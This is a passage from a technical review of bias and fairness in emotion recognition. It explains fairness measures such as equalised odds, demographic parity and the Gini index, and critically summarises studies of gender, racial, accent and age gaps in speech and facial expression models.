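7. To measure leakage, repeat the experiment with familiar speakers, keeping the test clips and the amount of training data the same.

Uncertainty should also be calculated over people instead of clips. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated studies in which 20 to 80 participants each supplied 8 to 30 records, and the features had no relation to the outcome. A test that treated every record as independent gave a significant result in 70% to 80% of the studies, when the rate should have been 5%. Adding participants didn't lower this rate. Resampling whole participants reduced it to between 10% and 17%. It came close to 5% when Alve shuffled the labels among participants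 and repeated the entire analysis after each shuffle.

Alve's simulations also show why the search for the best model should be repeated each time the labels are shuffled. Choosing the best of eight models once, before shuffling, produced a false effect 24% of the time. Repeating the search for every shuffle reduced this to 4%. Like the test for recognising participants, Alve's procedure is for outcomes that are fixed for each person, but clips of the same person also resemble one another in emotion datasets.

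A model can pass all these steps and still work much better for some people than for others, because its score on new speakers is an average. In Baah-Mensah and Owusu's strict test on EMO-DB, each round tested one person. The recurrent network with attention averaged 60%, and the standard deviation between rounds was 13 points. With some 54 clips per person, chance alone would have produced about seven points if all ten speakers had been equally easy. For wav2vec 2.0 the standard deviation was four points, about what chance alone would produce.

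Models that score better on average don't reliably perform more equally across speakers. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared models' overall unweighted average recall (UAR) with how unequal their scores were between speakers. In one case, models with higher UAR tended to be more equal, with a correlation of −0.34 between UAR and inequality. On the FAU-AIBO dataset, the two were almost unrelated.

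A speaker-independent test can also miss differences between groups. Testing on SAVEE, for example, can't show whether accuracy differs between women and men, because all its actors are men.

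## Measures of unequal accuracy between people and between groups

If a test set includes both women and men, researchers can score a model separately for each sex. The result depends on the measure they choose, because a model's overall scores for women and men can be equal even when its scores on particular emotions differ greatly between them.

### One set of predictions, several measures

Suppose a model labels clips as happy or neutral. The invented test set below has 100 clips from women and 100 from men, and half of each group's clips are happy.

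| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Happy clips labelled happy | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Neutral clips labelled neutral | 25 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| F1 for happy | 0.750 | 0.625 |
| F1 for neutral | 0.625 | 0.750 |
| Average F1 | 0.688 | 0.688 |

By accuracy or average F1, the model treats women and men equally. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Emo-bias*, found a similar pattern in models trained on Mandarin podcasts, where small differences in average F1 concealed gaps of 25 points or more on happy and neutral speech. They therefore calculate the difference for each emotion e and average the absolute values:

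d(e) = F1(e, women) − F1(e, men)

d = mean of |d(e)| over all emotions

Here d(happy) is +0.125 and d(neutral) is −0.125. A plain average would be zero, but the mean absolute value is 0.125.

F1 combines missed emotions with false alarms. The true-positive-rate (TPR) gap isolates the missed emotions by comparing recall:

TPR gap(e) = P(predicted e | labelled e, women) − P(predicted e | labelled e, men)

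For happy, this is 90% − 50%, or 40 percentage points. An emotion's false-positive rate is the share of clips without that emotion that the model labels with it. For happy, it is 50% for women and 10% for men, so the model wrongly calls neutral women happy five times as often as neutral men, even though F1 for happy is higher for women.

Equalised odds is the requirement that both rates be the same for every group. In general, for every predicted emotion e and every true emotion y:

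P(predicted e | labelled y, women) = P(predicted e | labelled y, men)

The example violates this by 40 points on both rates. A weaker requirement, equal opportunity, concerns only the true-positive rate.

Demographic parity ignores the labels and compares how often the model predicts each emotion:

Parity gap(e) = P(predicted e | women) − P(predicted e | men)

The model labels 70 of the women's clips happy and 30 of the men's, so this gap is also 40 points.

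Studies summarise these gaps over emotions in different ways. *EMO-Debias* (Lin, Chou and colleagues, 2025) squares the TPR gaps, averages them and takes the square root. This gives large gaps extra weight. Gaps of 40 and 0 points give 28, whereas their plain average is 20. For parity, it compares each group's rate of prediction with the overall rate and adds the squared differences over emotions, instead of averaging them, before taking the root. In the example, each group is 20 points from the overall rate for both emotions, so the result is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28. The same predictions therefore have a parity gap of 0.40 by one formula and 0.28 by another, so figures from different papers are comparable only if the formulas match.

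The measures can also move in opposite directions. *CO-VADA* (2025) presents a method that alters voices in the training data. When it was applied to CREMA-D-style emotion categories, the TPR gap for anger fell from 0.277 to 0.270 while the parity gap rose from 0.097 to 0.104. In *Is It Still Fair?* (2025), one model scored 75.2 for men and 73.2 for women on neutral speech but had an equalised-odds gap of 0.341.

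These gaps are informative only alongside a measure of accuracy, because a model that labels every clip neutral satisfies both parity and equalised odds. In *Emo-bias*, the models with the smallest average F1 gap used a simple acoustic feature called FBank, and the paper attributes their apparent fairness to poor recognition.

### When groups differ in how often they show an emotion

Demographic parity can mislead when one group really shows an emotion more often. Suppose 60 of 100 women's clips and 40 of 100 men's clips are happy. A model recognises 90% of happy clips and 70% of neutral ones for both sexes, so it satisfies equalised odds.

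| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Clips the model labels happy | 66% | 54% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 78% |
| F1 for happy | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The parity gap is 12 points, although the model treats a happy woman like a happy man and a neutral woman like a neutral man. If TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates and p is the share of a group's clips that are happy, then

P(predicted happy) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

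The gap is therefore (0.9 − 0.3) × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.12. It would be zero only if happiness were equally common in both groups or if the model's predictions were unrelated to happiness. As Lin and colleagues describe in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a useful model cannot satisfy both criteria when the groups' true rates differ. To remove the gap, a developer would have to make the model miss more happy women or call more neutral men happy.

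Accuracy and F1 also differ between the groups in this example. Accuracy is higher for women because more of their clips belong to the emotion that the model recognises better. The F1 gap of 0.09 arises because happy clips are rarer among men, so false alarms make up a larger share of the model's "happy" predictions for them. An F1 gap is therefore a reason to check the true- and false-positive rates, but does not by itself show unequal treatment.

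One advantage of parity over equalised odds is that it doesn't depend on labels, which may be biased. A model that has copied annotators' bias can satisfy equalised odds and still show a parity gap, but other evidence, such as action units, is needed to tell whether that gap is justified.

### Inequality between individual speakers

Group measures can all be zero while a model fails particular people. To measure inequality between speakers, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues use the Gini index, which economists use for incomes. If u_i is the score of speaker i, N the number of speakers and ū their mean score, then

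G = Σ_i Σ_j |u_i − u_j| / (2N²ū)

The sum covers all ordered pairs, so each pair of speakers counts twice. Suppose five speakers have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.6. The ten pairwise differences add up to 3.6, or 7.2 when each counts twice. The denominator is 2 × 25 × 0.6 = 30, so G = 7.2/30 = 0.24.

The paper's printed formula lacks the factor of 2N² and would give 12 for these speakers. The mistake is probably only in the formula, because the paper's definition in words is correct and its results lie between 0 and 1.

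An index of 0 means that everyone has the same score, whether that score is high or low. Halving all five accuracies would leave the index at 0.24, but raising each by 0.1 would lower it to 0.21, even though the differences between speakers would not change. A more accurate model can therefore look more equal just because the index divides by the mean.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues calculated the index from each speaker's UAR. They left out models that barely beat guessing, because these could appear equal by performing poorly for every speaker. The table gives the average index and its rank correlation with overall UAR. A negative correlation means that models with higher overall UAR tended to be more equal across speakers. FAU-AIBO contains German children's speech, which the study classified into two or five categories.

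| Task | Average Gini index | Correlation with UAR |
|---|---|---|
| MSP-Podcast | 0.329 | −0.344 |
| FAU-AIBO, two classes | 0.078 | 0.075 |
| FAU-AIBO, five classes | 0.139 | −0.015 |

On MSP-Podcast, 33 of the 43 audio models in the main comparison were accurate enough to include. With 33 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to about zero, and some of the correlation may come from dividing by the mean. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that improving a model's overall UAR also makes it fairer to individuals.

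Model size had no consistent effect either. On MSP-Podcast, models that required more computation were slightly more equal, with a correlation of −0.25 between computation and the index. On the two-class version of FAU-AIBO, such models were clearly less equal, with a correlation of 0.55.

### How few clips exaggerate inequality

Part of any measured inequality is due to chance. If every speaker had a true accuracy of 60% and supplied ten clips, the Gini index would still average about 0.15, or about 0.05 with 100 clips each. UAR is even noisier than accuracy, because a speaker with one angry clip can only have a recall of 0% or 100% for anger. The higher index on MSP-Podcast may partly reflect how many clips each speaker has.

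*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that common summaries of differences between groups are too high on average, because errors in the individual scores increase the differences more than they reduce them. The summaries examined include the largest difference and the variance. The paper does not examine the Gini index, but its argument about absolute differences also applies to the index's numerator.

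For the variance they give a simple correction:

Corrected variance = observed variance − average of p(1 − p)/n

Here p is a group's measured accuracy and n is its number of clips. The same formula works for individual speakers. The five accuracies above have an observed variance of 0.085. With ten clips per speaker, the average to subtract is 0.017, which leaves 0.068, so most of that inequality would be real.

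Confidence intervals also need a correction. Researchers often calculate them by bootstrapping, redrawing the data at random many times and recalculating the measure each time. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with 50 observations each and the same true accuracy. In 1,000 repetitions, the usual 95% interval for the variance between groups never contained the true value of zero. The interval for the corrected variance never did either, because redrawing noisy data adds a second round of noise. When they subtracted roughly twice the original correction, the interval contained zero in 99.7% of repetitions. After the same adjustment on real census data, it was no longer clear that a model's true-positive rate differed by race and age.

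### How many speakers a comparison needs

*Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers comparing groups average over each speaker's clips before averaging over speakers. Suppose one woman has 90 clips and an accuracy of 90%, and another has ten clips and an accuracy of 30%. Pooling the clips gives 84%, which mostly reflects the first woman's accuracy. Averaging over the two women gives 60%.

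The number of speakers also limits how small a gap a test can detect. Herron and colleagues give the number needed in each group as

n > 2(z_α + z_β)²σ² / δ²

where δ is the gap, σ the standard deviation between speakers, and the two z values depend on the desired confidence and the chance of detecting a real gap. For a gap of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.15, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detection, they arrive at about 35 speakers per group. That is the number for a two-sided test; the one-sided test they describe would need 28. Their standard deviation comes from word error rates in speech recognition, and emotion scores may vary more between speakers.

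Under the same assumptions, a two-sided test would need about 141 speakers per group to detect a gap of 0.05. With the five women and five men in IEMOCAP, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.27 or more. More clips per speaker would make each person's score more precise but wouldn't reduce the real differences between people, so they can't replace more speakers.

Alve's warning about treating records as independent applies here too. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, simulated speech-recognition errors in blocks of 30 related clips. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true difference between two systems 78.1% of the time when the within-block correlation setting was 0.05, and only 41.2% of the time when it was 0.4. Resampling whole blocks instead of individual clips raised both figures to about 95%. For a comparison of women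 and men, this means resampling whole speakers within each sex.

Herron and colleagues also suggest that researchers may leave out speakers with extreme scores when a group is small. This can give a steadier estimate of the group's typical performance, but it removes the people a measure of individual fairness is meant to identify. Researchers who do this should also report the results with those speakers included.

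### Several attributes at once

Dividing people by one attribute can produce a misleading accuracy gap if the groups also differ in another. Herron and colleagues note that men in Fair-speech, a speech-recognition benchmark, had twice the word error rate of women but were also far more likely to be African American. Sex alone may therefore not explain the difference. Comparing women and men of the same race would help, but each further division leaves fewer speakers in each group. Dividing CREMA-D's 91 actors into two categories each for sex, race, ethnicity and age would create 16 groups averaging fewer than six actors.

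Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, avoid this division with a measure they call Weighted-Attribute Fairness. For each clip and emotion, they calculate an error from the probability ŷ that the emotion model assigned:

error = −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

Here y is 1 if the clip has that emotion and 0 otherwise, so a confident mistake counts more than a narrow one. They then train another model to predict these errors from the speaker's four attributes and 100 features of the speech. Each attribute is coded as 1 or −1, with 1 for men, Caucasians, non-Hispanic people and those aged 20 to 35. Each attribute's weight in this model is its fairness score. A positive score means larger errors for the group coded 1, and zero means no association.

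On CREMA-D, the largest scores were for sex. For happy speech they were 0.140 with HuBERT and 0.180 with WavLM, meaning larger errors for men. Errors were also larger for men on fear, but for women on the other four emotions. With HuBERT, the six scores for sex average less than 0.01, so an overall score would have hidden nearly all of these differences. No score for race, ethnicity or age exceeded 0.08 with either model.

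The measure's advantage over simpler ones is less clear. Ogunnubi and colleagues tested it on artificial predictions to which they had added known biases. Its scores correlated at 0.82 with the strength of the link between attribute and error, compared with 0.59 for equal opportunity. But the false-positive rate did nearly as well, at −0.79, and had a marginally stronger rank correlation. The test also favoured the new measure, because the biases were changes in the predicted probabilities, which the new measure uses directly.

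A more basic limitation is that one weight per attribute can't represent a bias that affects only a combination of attributes. In one of the paper's artificial examples, the error for anger is 0.9 for young men and 0.1 for everyone else. If the four combinations of age and sex are equally common, the best-fitting sum of separate age and sex effects predicts 0.7 for young men, 0.3 for young women and older men, and −0.1 for older women. This understates the error for young men and overstates it for young women and older men. The paper describes its error model both as linear and as a network with a hidden layer. A hidden layer could represent such combinations, but then a single weight would no longer describe an attribute's effect.

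The CREMA-D scores also lack confidence intervals, and the random 80:20 split of clips almost certainly put the same actors in the training and test data. The speech features may reveal a speaker's sex. If so, they can account for some of the difference between women and men, and the score for sex will be too small.

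## Gaps found in speech emotion recognition

Much of the evidence on unequal accuracy in speech emotion recognition concerns women and men, and studies disagree about whose emotions the models recognise better. *Gender de-biasing in speech emotion recognition* (Gorrostieta, Lotfian and colleagues, 2019) found a large disadvantage for women. Its model estimated activation (calm to excited) on an early version of MSP-Podcast. The model's concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) was 0.684 overall, but 0.234 lower for women than for men.

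Women supplied 18% of the training clips but 67% of the test clips. The team also suspected that its acoustic features contributed to the gap, since they may describe low voices better than high ones. The gap might be even wider on real telephone calls. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, Lin and colleagues cite evidence that the codecs used to compress calls degrade women's speech more than men's.

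### Ninety-six models on six datasets

*Emo-bias*, the 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, covers far more models. They took features from 15 self-supervised speech models and one classical acoustic method, FBank, and trained the same small network on each set of features with each of six datasets, which gave 96 emotion models. Four datasets contain acted speech. The other two, MSP-Podcast in English and BIIC-Podcast in Taiwanese Mandarin, contain natural speech from podcasts.

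Averaged over emotions, F1 was usually higher for women, by less than three points in most cases. The gaps on single emotions were much larger. On BIIC-Podcast, men's F1 was about 25 points higher for neutral speech, and women's was about 29 points higher for happy speech. On MSP-Podcast, which has the same emotion categories, those two gaps were only about three and two points. The largest gap there was for anger, where women's F1 was about nine points higher.

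The size of the gap depended more on the dataset than on the pretrained model. Across the 15 self-supervised models, the average absolute gap ranged from 8.4 to 11.3 points on BIIC-Podcast and from 2.7 to 4.2 on IEMOCAP. Averaged over all six datasets, the gap was 6.3 points for the most biased model and 4.9 for the least biased.

On BIIC-Podcast, most of the models with published results by emotion had a gap of exactly zero between the sexes for disgust, probably only because they recognised no disgust in either sex.

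### How much the training labels explain

Lin and colleagues suspected that the gaps came from the training labels. For each emotion, they subtracted its average share of the men's labels from its average share of the women's. They correlated these differences with the F1 gaps across the emotions in each dataset. The last column below gives the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant at the 5% level for the number of emotions in the dataset.

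| Dataset | Speech | Emotions | Correlations, 16 models | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-IMPROV | Acted | 4 | 0.59 to 1.00 | 0.95 |
| CREMA-D | Acted | 6 | 0.62 to 0.96 | 0.81 |
| IEMOCAP | Acted | 9 | 0.41 to 0.94 | 0.67 |
| BIIC-NNIME | Acted | 11 | 0.35 to 0.73 | 0.60 |
| BIIC-Podcast | Natural | 8 | 0.31 to 0.62 | 0.71 |
| MSP-Podcast | Natural | 8 | 0.22 to 0.48 | 0.71 |

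The correlations are generally stronger for acted speech, but a correlation across so few emotions is very imprecise, because four points can lie close to a straight line by chance. Only two of the 16 correlations on MSP-IMPROV pass the threshold, and none on the podcast datasets do. The 16 models also aren't 16 independent tests, because they share the same labels and test clips.

The consistent direction is better evidence, since all 96 correlations are positive. Even if each dataset counts as a single trial, six positive results would occur by chance only one time in 64. The study gives fair support for some link between labels and gaps, but little evidence of how strong it is.

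The link could also be partly arithmetical, because F1 is lower for the sex that shows an emotion less often, even if a model has the same true- and false-positive rates for both sexes. A model that recognises 70% of happy clips and wrongly labels 20% of other clips happy has an F1 of 0.70 if 40% of the clips are happy, but 0.40 if only 10% are. That difference is about as large as the women's advantage on BIIC-Podcast. Lin and colleagues report F1 without separate true- and false-positive rates, so we can't rule this out from their results.

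UAR doesn't have this problem, and *Is It Still Fair?* reports it by sex for models trained on MSP-Podcast and transferred to BIIC-Podcast. For neutral speech, UAR was 7 to 14 points higher for men with all three transfer methods. For happy speech, it was about 13 points higher for women with one method, but 6 and 17 points higher for men with the other two. The men's advantage on neutral speech may therefore be real, but the women's advantage on happy speech looks less certain.

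Even the result for neutral speech needs caution, because the paper reports results for one of its fairness methods in two tables that disagree. On neutral Mandarin speech, the score is eight points higher for men in one table and nine points higher for women in the other.

### Whether pretrained models pass on their biases

A pretrained model could introduce bias before it receives any emotion labels. If older people in its training recordings sounded unhappy more often, the model might represent older voices as similar to unhappy ones. *Pre-trained Speech Processing Models Contain Human-Like Biases* (Slaughter, Greenberg and colleagues, 2023) looked for such associations in 16 models from the wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and Whisper families.

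They compared each model's representations of clips from two groups, X and Y, with its representations of 60 pleasant and 60 unpleasant clips. For each clip w from either group, they calculated

s(w) = average similarity to pleasant clips − average similarity to unpleasant clips

d = (mean s for X − mean s for Y) / standard deviation of s over both groups

A positive d means that the model represents group X as closer to pleasant speech. The table shows how many models had a positive d. In earlier psychological tests, people also tended to associate the first group in each row with pleasantness.

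| Group X | Group Y | Models with positive d |
|---|---|---|
| US accents | Foreign accents | 15 of 16 |
| Younger speakers | Older speakers | 15 of 16 |
| Women | Men | 14 of 16 |
| European Americans | African Americans | 14 of 16 |
| Speakers without a disability | Speakers with a disability | 14 of 16 |
| Human voices | Synthetic voices | 6 of 16 |

In every comparison except race, the two groups spoke the same text. The recordings for race came from unscripted interviews, apparently in two separate collections, so differences in recording conditions may have contributed to the gap.

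Slaughter and colleagues then trained emotion models on top of the pretrained ones and used them to predict valence for the same groups. In 66 of 96 comparisons, or 69%, the group closer to pleasant speech in the pretrained model also received higher valence predictions. They concluded that biases in pretrained models can carry over to emotion recognition.

Lin and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied the same association test to women's and men's voices in their 15 self-supervised models, and checked whether models with stronger associations also had larger F1 gaps in the corresponding direction, favouring women on positive emotions and men on negative ones. They repeated this with several sets of pleasant and unpleasant clips. The correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.56, and only four of the 48 were statistically significant, two positive and two negative.

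*Emo-bias* suggests two reasons for the disagreement. Slaughter and colleagues trained their emotion models on only 1,800 clips, while the *Emo-bias* models had at least 4,000 each. Slaughter and colleagues also compared only the direction of the two biases, not their size.

If 14 of 16 pretrained models favoured women, and so did 14 of the 16 emotion models built on them, the direction of bias would match in about 78% of pairs by chance. Agreement of 69% therefore doesn't show that a more biased pretrained model produces a more biased emotion model.

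The training data may also have made agreement more likely. The 1,800 clips came from six young actors, and the pleasant and unpleasant clips in the association test came from the same collection. Both stages therefore measured how closely a group's voices resembled the pleasant speech of the same six people. This can't be the whole explanation, because when Lin and colleagues used one dataset for both stages, the correlations were negative, between −0.22 and −0.33.

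Finally, the two studies measured different outcomes. Slaughter and colleagues compared average predictions and couldn't measure accuracy because they had no emotion labels for the groups' clips. Lin and colleagues compared F1. A model could rate every woman's voice as slightly too pleasant without having a lower F1 for either sex. Both results can be true if pretrained models tend to shift predictions in the same direction and the differences between those models explain little of the gap in accuracy.

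The associations seem to come from training and not just from the sound of the voices. *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports a gender d of 1.04 for HuBERT Base and 1.21 for wav2vec 2.0 Base, compared with −0.04 to 0.50 for four classical acoustic features. However, one small version of wav2vec 2.0 scored only 0.07, so training doesn't always produce a strong association.

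### Speech language models with and without transcripts

Speech language models are large language models that accept audio and follow instructions. Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ERM-MinMaxGAP*, tested five of them on MELD-ST, which contains English dialogue from the television series *Friends* and matching Japanese and German speech. The models had to choose among seven emotions without further training, using the audio alone in one condition and the audio with a correct transcript in the other.

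The table gives F1, weighted by how common each emotion is, and the average of the differences between women and men in recall, false-positive rate, F1 and accuracy. The first figure in each cell is for audio alone and the second is for audio with a transcript.

| Model | F1 (%) | Average gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 34.9 → 34.6 | 5.5 → 4.4 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 44.8 → 50.0 | 5.6 → 3.3 |
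| GPT-4o mini audio | 45.9 → 52.7 | 4.4 → 5.0 |
| Kimi-Audio | 40.3 → 42.3 | 5.3 → 4.0 |
| Ultravox | 27.4 → 32.5 | 1.9 → 4.9 |

Adding the transcript raised F1 in four of the five models, but narrowed the gender gap in only three and widened it in two. Ultravox had the smallest gap with audio alone, but recognised emotion worst. For GPT-4o mini, the transcript narrowed the gap in English and widened it in German and Japanese.

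The differences between languages were sometimes much larger than those between the sexes. With audio alone, Kimi-Audio had an F1 of 57.9% in English and 23.9% in Japanese, while Voxtral-Mini did slightly better in Japanese (46.6%) than in English (42.0%). MELD-ST has matching dialogue in the two languages, which makes this a better comparison than one between unrelated datasets, but the voices differ. The dataset also keeps the original emotion labels, so a Japanese line spoken in a different tone may have the wrong label.

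The gender gaps are imprecise because the test set has only about 1,500 clips of each sex. At an accuracy of 50%, a model with no real gap would still show a difference of about 1.5 points on average. *Friends* also has six main characters, so a gap between women and men may largely reflect how a few actors perform.

### A penalty on the largest gender gap

Pang and colleagues also developed a training method, ERM-MinMaxGAP, and applied it to Qwen2-Audio. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error that is high when the model assigns a low probability to the correct emotion. The new method adds a penalty based on the language with the largest difference between women and men:

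total loss = average loss + λ × (largest gender gap in loss)²

Suppose the average losses for women and men are 1.2 and 1.0 in English, 1.3 and 1.2 in German, and 1.5 and 1.1 in Japanese. The largest gap is 0.4, in Japanese, so the penalty is 0.16λ. The penalty uses the largest gap so that small gaps in two languages can't offset a large one in the third.

The weight λ starts at zero, so the model first learns to recognise emotion. At intervals during training, the program measures the gap on separate validation data and updates the weight:

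new λ = old λ + 0.5 × (measured gap − 0.02)

It keeps the adaptive weight λ between 0 and 10. A gap of 0.12 would raise λ by 0.05, and a gap below 0.02 would lower it. The table compares adaptive weighting with ordinary training and with fixed weights.

| Training | F1, audio | Gap, audio | F1, with transcript | Gap, with transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 5.5 | 34.6% | 4.4 |
| Ordinary | 47.5% | 5.0 | 56.1% | 3.4 |
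| Fixed λ = 1 | 32.7% | 3.7 | 47.6% | 2.9 |
| Fixed λ = 10 | 29.7% | 2.5 | 30.9% | 2.5 |
| Adaptive λ | 51.4% | 4.3 | 57.7% | 3.5 |

The paper's main comparison is with GPT-4o mini, which had no training on MELD-ST. Compared with ordinary training of the same model, which is a fairer baseline, the adaptive method raised F1 by 3.9 points with audio alone and narrowed the average gap by 0.6. With transcripts, F1 rose by 1.6 points and the gap widened by 0.1. These changes in the gap are small enough to be due to chance, and the paper gives results for only one random seed.

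The average also doesn't show that some gaps changed in opposite directions. With audio alone, the recall gap fell from 11.3 to 6.4 points, while the accuracy gap rose from 3.1 to 4.4. The fixed weights reduced the average gap further but lowered F1 substantially.

The results may also contain an error. Pang and colleagues also trained a version that doesn't square the gap. With audio alone, all seven of its scores match the main version's to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely for two separately trained models.

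Tests of newer models also find gender gaps. In a September 2026 audit by Shamsaie and Modarressi, gpt-realtime-2 recognised speaking style in 71.4% of female voices and 65.2% of male voices, while gemini-3.1-flash-live did so in 73.0% and 67.9%. All the voices were synthetic, so part of the gap may come from how the speech generator produces each style in a male voice.

### Fairness in a second language

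A model that treats women and men fairly in one language may not in another. *Is It Still Fair?* tested this by reweighting training examples to make a model fairer on English podcasts, then measuring equalised odds on English and Mandarin. The figures below are the equalised-odds gaps before and after reweighting.

| Emotion | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.341 → 0.256 | 0.515 → 0.401 |
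| Happiness | 0.351 → 0.194 | 0.565 → 0.512 |
| Anger | 0.384 → 0.168 | 0.459 → 0.416 |
| Sadness | 0.322 → 0.224 | 0.549 → 0.415 |

The paper concludes that the improvement does not carry over to Mandarin, but its figures are more mixed. The gap fell at least as much in Mandarin as in English for neutral speech and sadness, but most of the improvement was lost for happiness and anger. The Mandarin gaps were larger from the start and stayed above 0.4 for every emotion, so a developer who tested only in English would have greatly underestimated them.

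### Accent, race and age

The accuracy studies by Gorrostieta, Lin, Pang and their colleagues, and *Is It Still Fair?*, compare only women and men. The CREMA-D dataset allows broader comparisons, and Ogunnubi and colleagues found that errors on it were only weakly associated with race, ethnicity and age. For accent, Slaughter and colleagues report predicted valence, which can show a systematic shift but not how often the model is wrong.

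Derington, Wierstorf and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Correctness, Fairness, and Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition Models*, developed tests for accent, language, sex and pitch. The accent test uses recordings of ten people from each of 31 accent groups reading the same English paragraph, and compares the model's predictions for each group with its predictions for all speakers. The language test makes the same comparison using 2,000 clips in each of six languages. These recordings have no emotion labels, so these two tests can't measure accuracy.

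To set the pass marks, Derington and colleagues simulated models that guess at random and recorded the largest difference between groups in 1,000 repetitions. This prevents a model from failing by chance, but it makes the test lenient when there are few clips. A model can label speakers with one accent as angry 22 percentage points more often than speakers overall and still pass. For language, where there are more clips, the limit is 10 points. Derington and colleagues warn that passing doesn't prove a model fair.

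Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025) tested directly for age differences in a small experiment, reported in *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*. Twelve teenagers and 12 adults over 55 tried to express target emotions in Danish and English while a model rated their voices. They found no significant difference by age or language. With 12 people per group, however, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 between-speaker standard deviations or more, so the experiment could have missed a substantial age gap.

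A speaker's age can affect a model's decisions even when the model recognizes emotion poorly. In *MedVoiceBias* (Tam and Chen, 2025), one audio model recommended surgery for 85.3% of cases read in young voices and 73.5% of the same cases read in old voices, although it correctly identified only 12.2% of emotions.

Race could also affect emotion recognition through transcription errors. Shamsaie and Modarressi cite a study in which five commercial speech recognisers got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. An emotion model that relies on such transcripts would get less accurate text for Black speakers. Pang and colleagues supplied correct transcripts, so their benchmark doesn't capture this effect.

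## Gaps found in facial expression recognition

Speech studies have mostly compared women and men, while research on faces also covers race and age. *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018), one of the best-known studies of faces, compared the emotion scores that two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, assigned to photographs of Black and white professional basketball players.

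### Basketball players with matching smiles

In an article for The Conversation, Rhue reports that across 400 official portraits, Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as white players on average, and Microsoft's service scored them as three times as contemptuous. Because white players might have smiled more, Rhue sorted players into bands by smile score and compared Black and white players only within the same band. Face++ still gave Black players higher anger scores at every level of smiling. Microsoft's service gave them higher contempt scores when expressions were ambiguous, but the difference disappeared as smiles widened.

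Face++ gave nearly the same smile scores, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100, to Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white. But it rated Collison 39.2% happy and 27% angry, and Hayward 59.7% happy and 0.13% angry.

These differences are evidence of unequal treatment, because people with the same smile got different scores. But the photographs have no emotion labels, so nobody can calculate how often either service was wrong, or tell whether it overestimated Black players' anger or underestimated white players'. The difference in anger scores also may not be entirely due to unequal treatment. Smile scores give little information about the brows, and if Black players lowered their brows more often, part of the difference would reflect a real difference in expression.

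### Posed expressions with known labels

*Emotion-based Stereotypes in Image Analysis Services* (Kyriakou, Kleanthous and colleagues, 2020) tested services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft on the Chicago Face Database, where people pose specific expressions, so the intended expression in each photo is known. On angry faces, Amazon's average anger score was 57.7 out of 100 for Black men and 39.1 for white men. Microsoft's averages were 0.42 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Google's service showed no significant differences, but it returns only broad categories such as "likely", which could hide small differences.

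Kyriakou and colleagues interpret Black men's higher anger scores as support for the stereotype of the angry Black man. But these men were posing anger, so the higher scores were more accurate, and the services were more likely to miss anger in white men. A stereotype should also raise anger scores for Black people who are not posing anger, but there is little evidence of this. No service's scores differed significantly by race on neutral faces. On happy faces, Amazon gave Black women higher anger scores than white women, but the averages were only 2.3 and 0.8 out of 100.

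To compare the software with people, Kyriakou and colleagues showed the posed emotions to 321 crowdworkers in the United States and 371 in India. The Americans recognised anger in 67% of cases for both Black and white men, while the Indians recognised it in 44% of cases for Black men and 50% for white men. Black men's anger was therefore no more obvious to people, so it is less likely that the software's results arose because Black men posed anger more intensely. However, the crowdworkers weren't a random sample. The platform rejected workers whose accuracy was below 70%, which may have removed some of the most biased.

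Both audits are out of date, since they describe software from 2020 or earlier, but companies still sell software that labels emotions. *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* (Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) lists FaceReader, AFFDEX 2.0 and EmoVU among the commercial products.

FaceReader has also shown a racial gap in accuracy. *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance* tested it on faces whose expressions all human judges had labelled the same way. FaceReader classified all 89 white faces correctly, but only 85% of the 173 East Asian faces. DeepFace, a free program, classified 87% of the white faces and 71% of the East Asian faces correctly. Because the judges agreed on every face, it is unlikely that the East Asian expressions were harder to read. However,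 the two groups' photographs came from different collections, so lighting or image quality may have contributed to the gap.

### Three models on RAF-DB

Xu, White and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition*, tested whether changes in training narrow the gaps. They compared three models on RAF-DB, a set of web images labelled for seven expressions as well as sex, race and age group. The baseline was an ordinary image network, ResNet-18. The attribute-aware model received the person's sex, race and age as well as the image, so it could interpret the same features differently for different groups.

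The disentangled model was meant to discard those attributes. Extra branches of the network tried to predict them from the image features, and a "confusion loss" penalised features that made this possible:

confusion loss = −Σ_j (1/K_j) Σ_s ln p_s

Here K_j is the number of groups for attribute j, and p_s is the probability that the branch assigns to group s. For sex, the loss is 0.69 if the branch assigns 50% to each group, and 1.20 if it assigns 90% to one and 10% to the other. A second loss trained the branches to predict the attributes well, because a branch that had learned nothing would also assign 50% to each.

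The table shows unweighted average recall (UAR) for the versions trained with altered copies of the images, such as rotated or mirrored ones.

| Group | Test images | Baseline | Attribute-aware | Disentangled |
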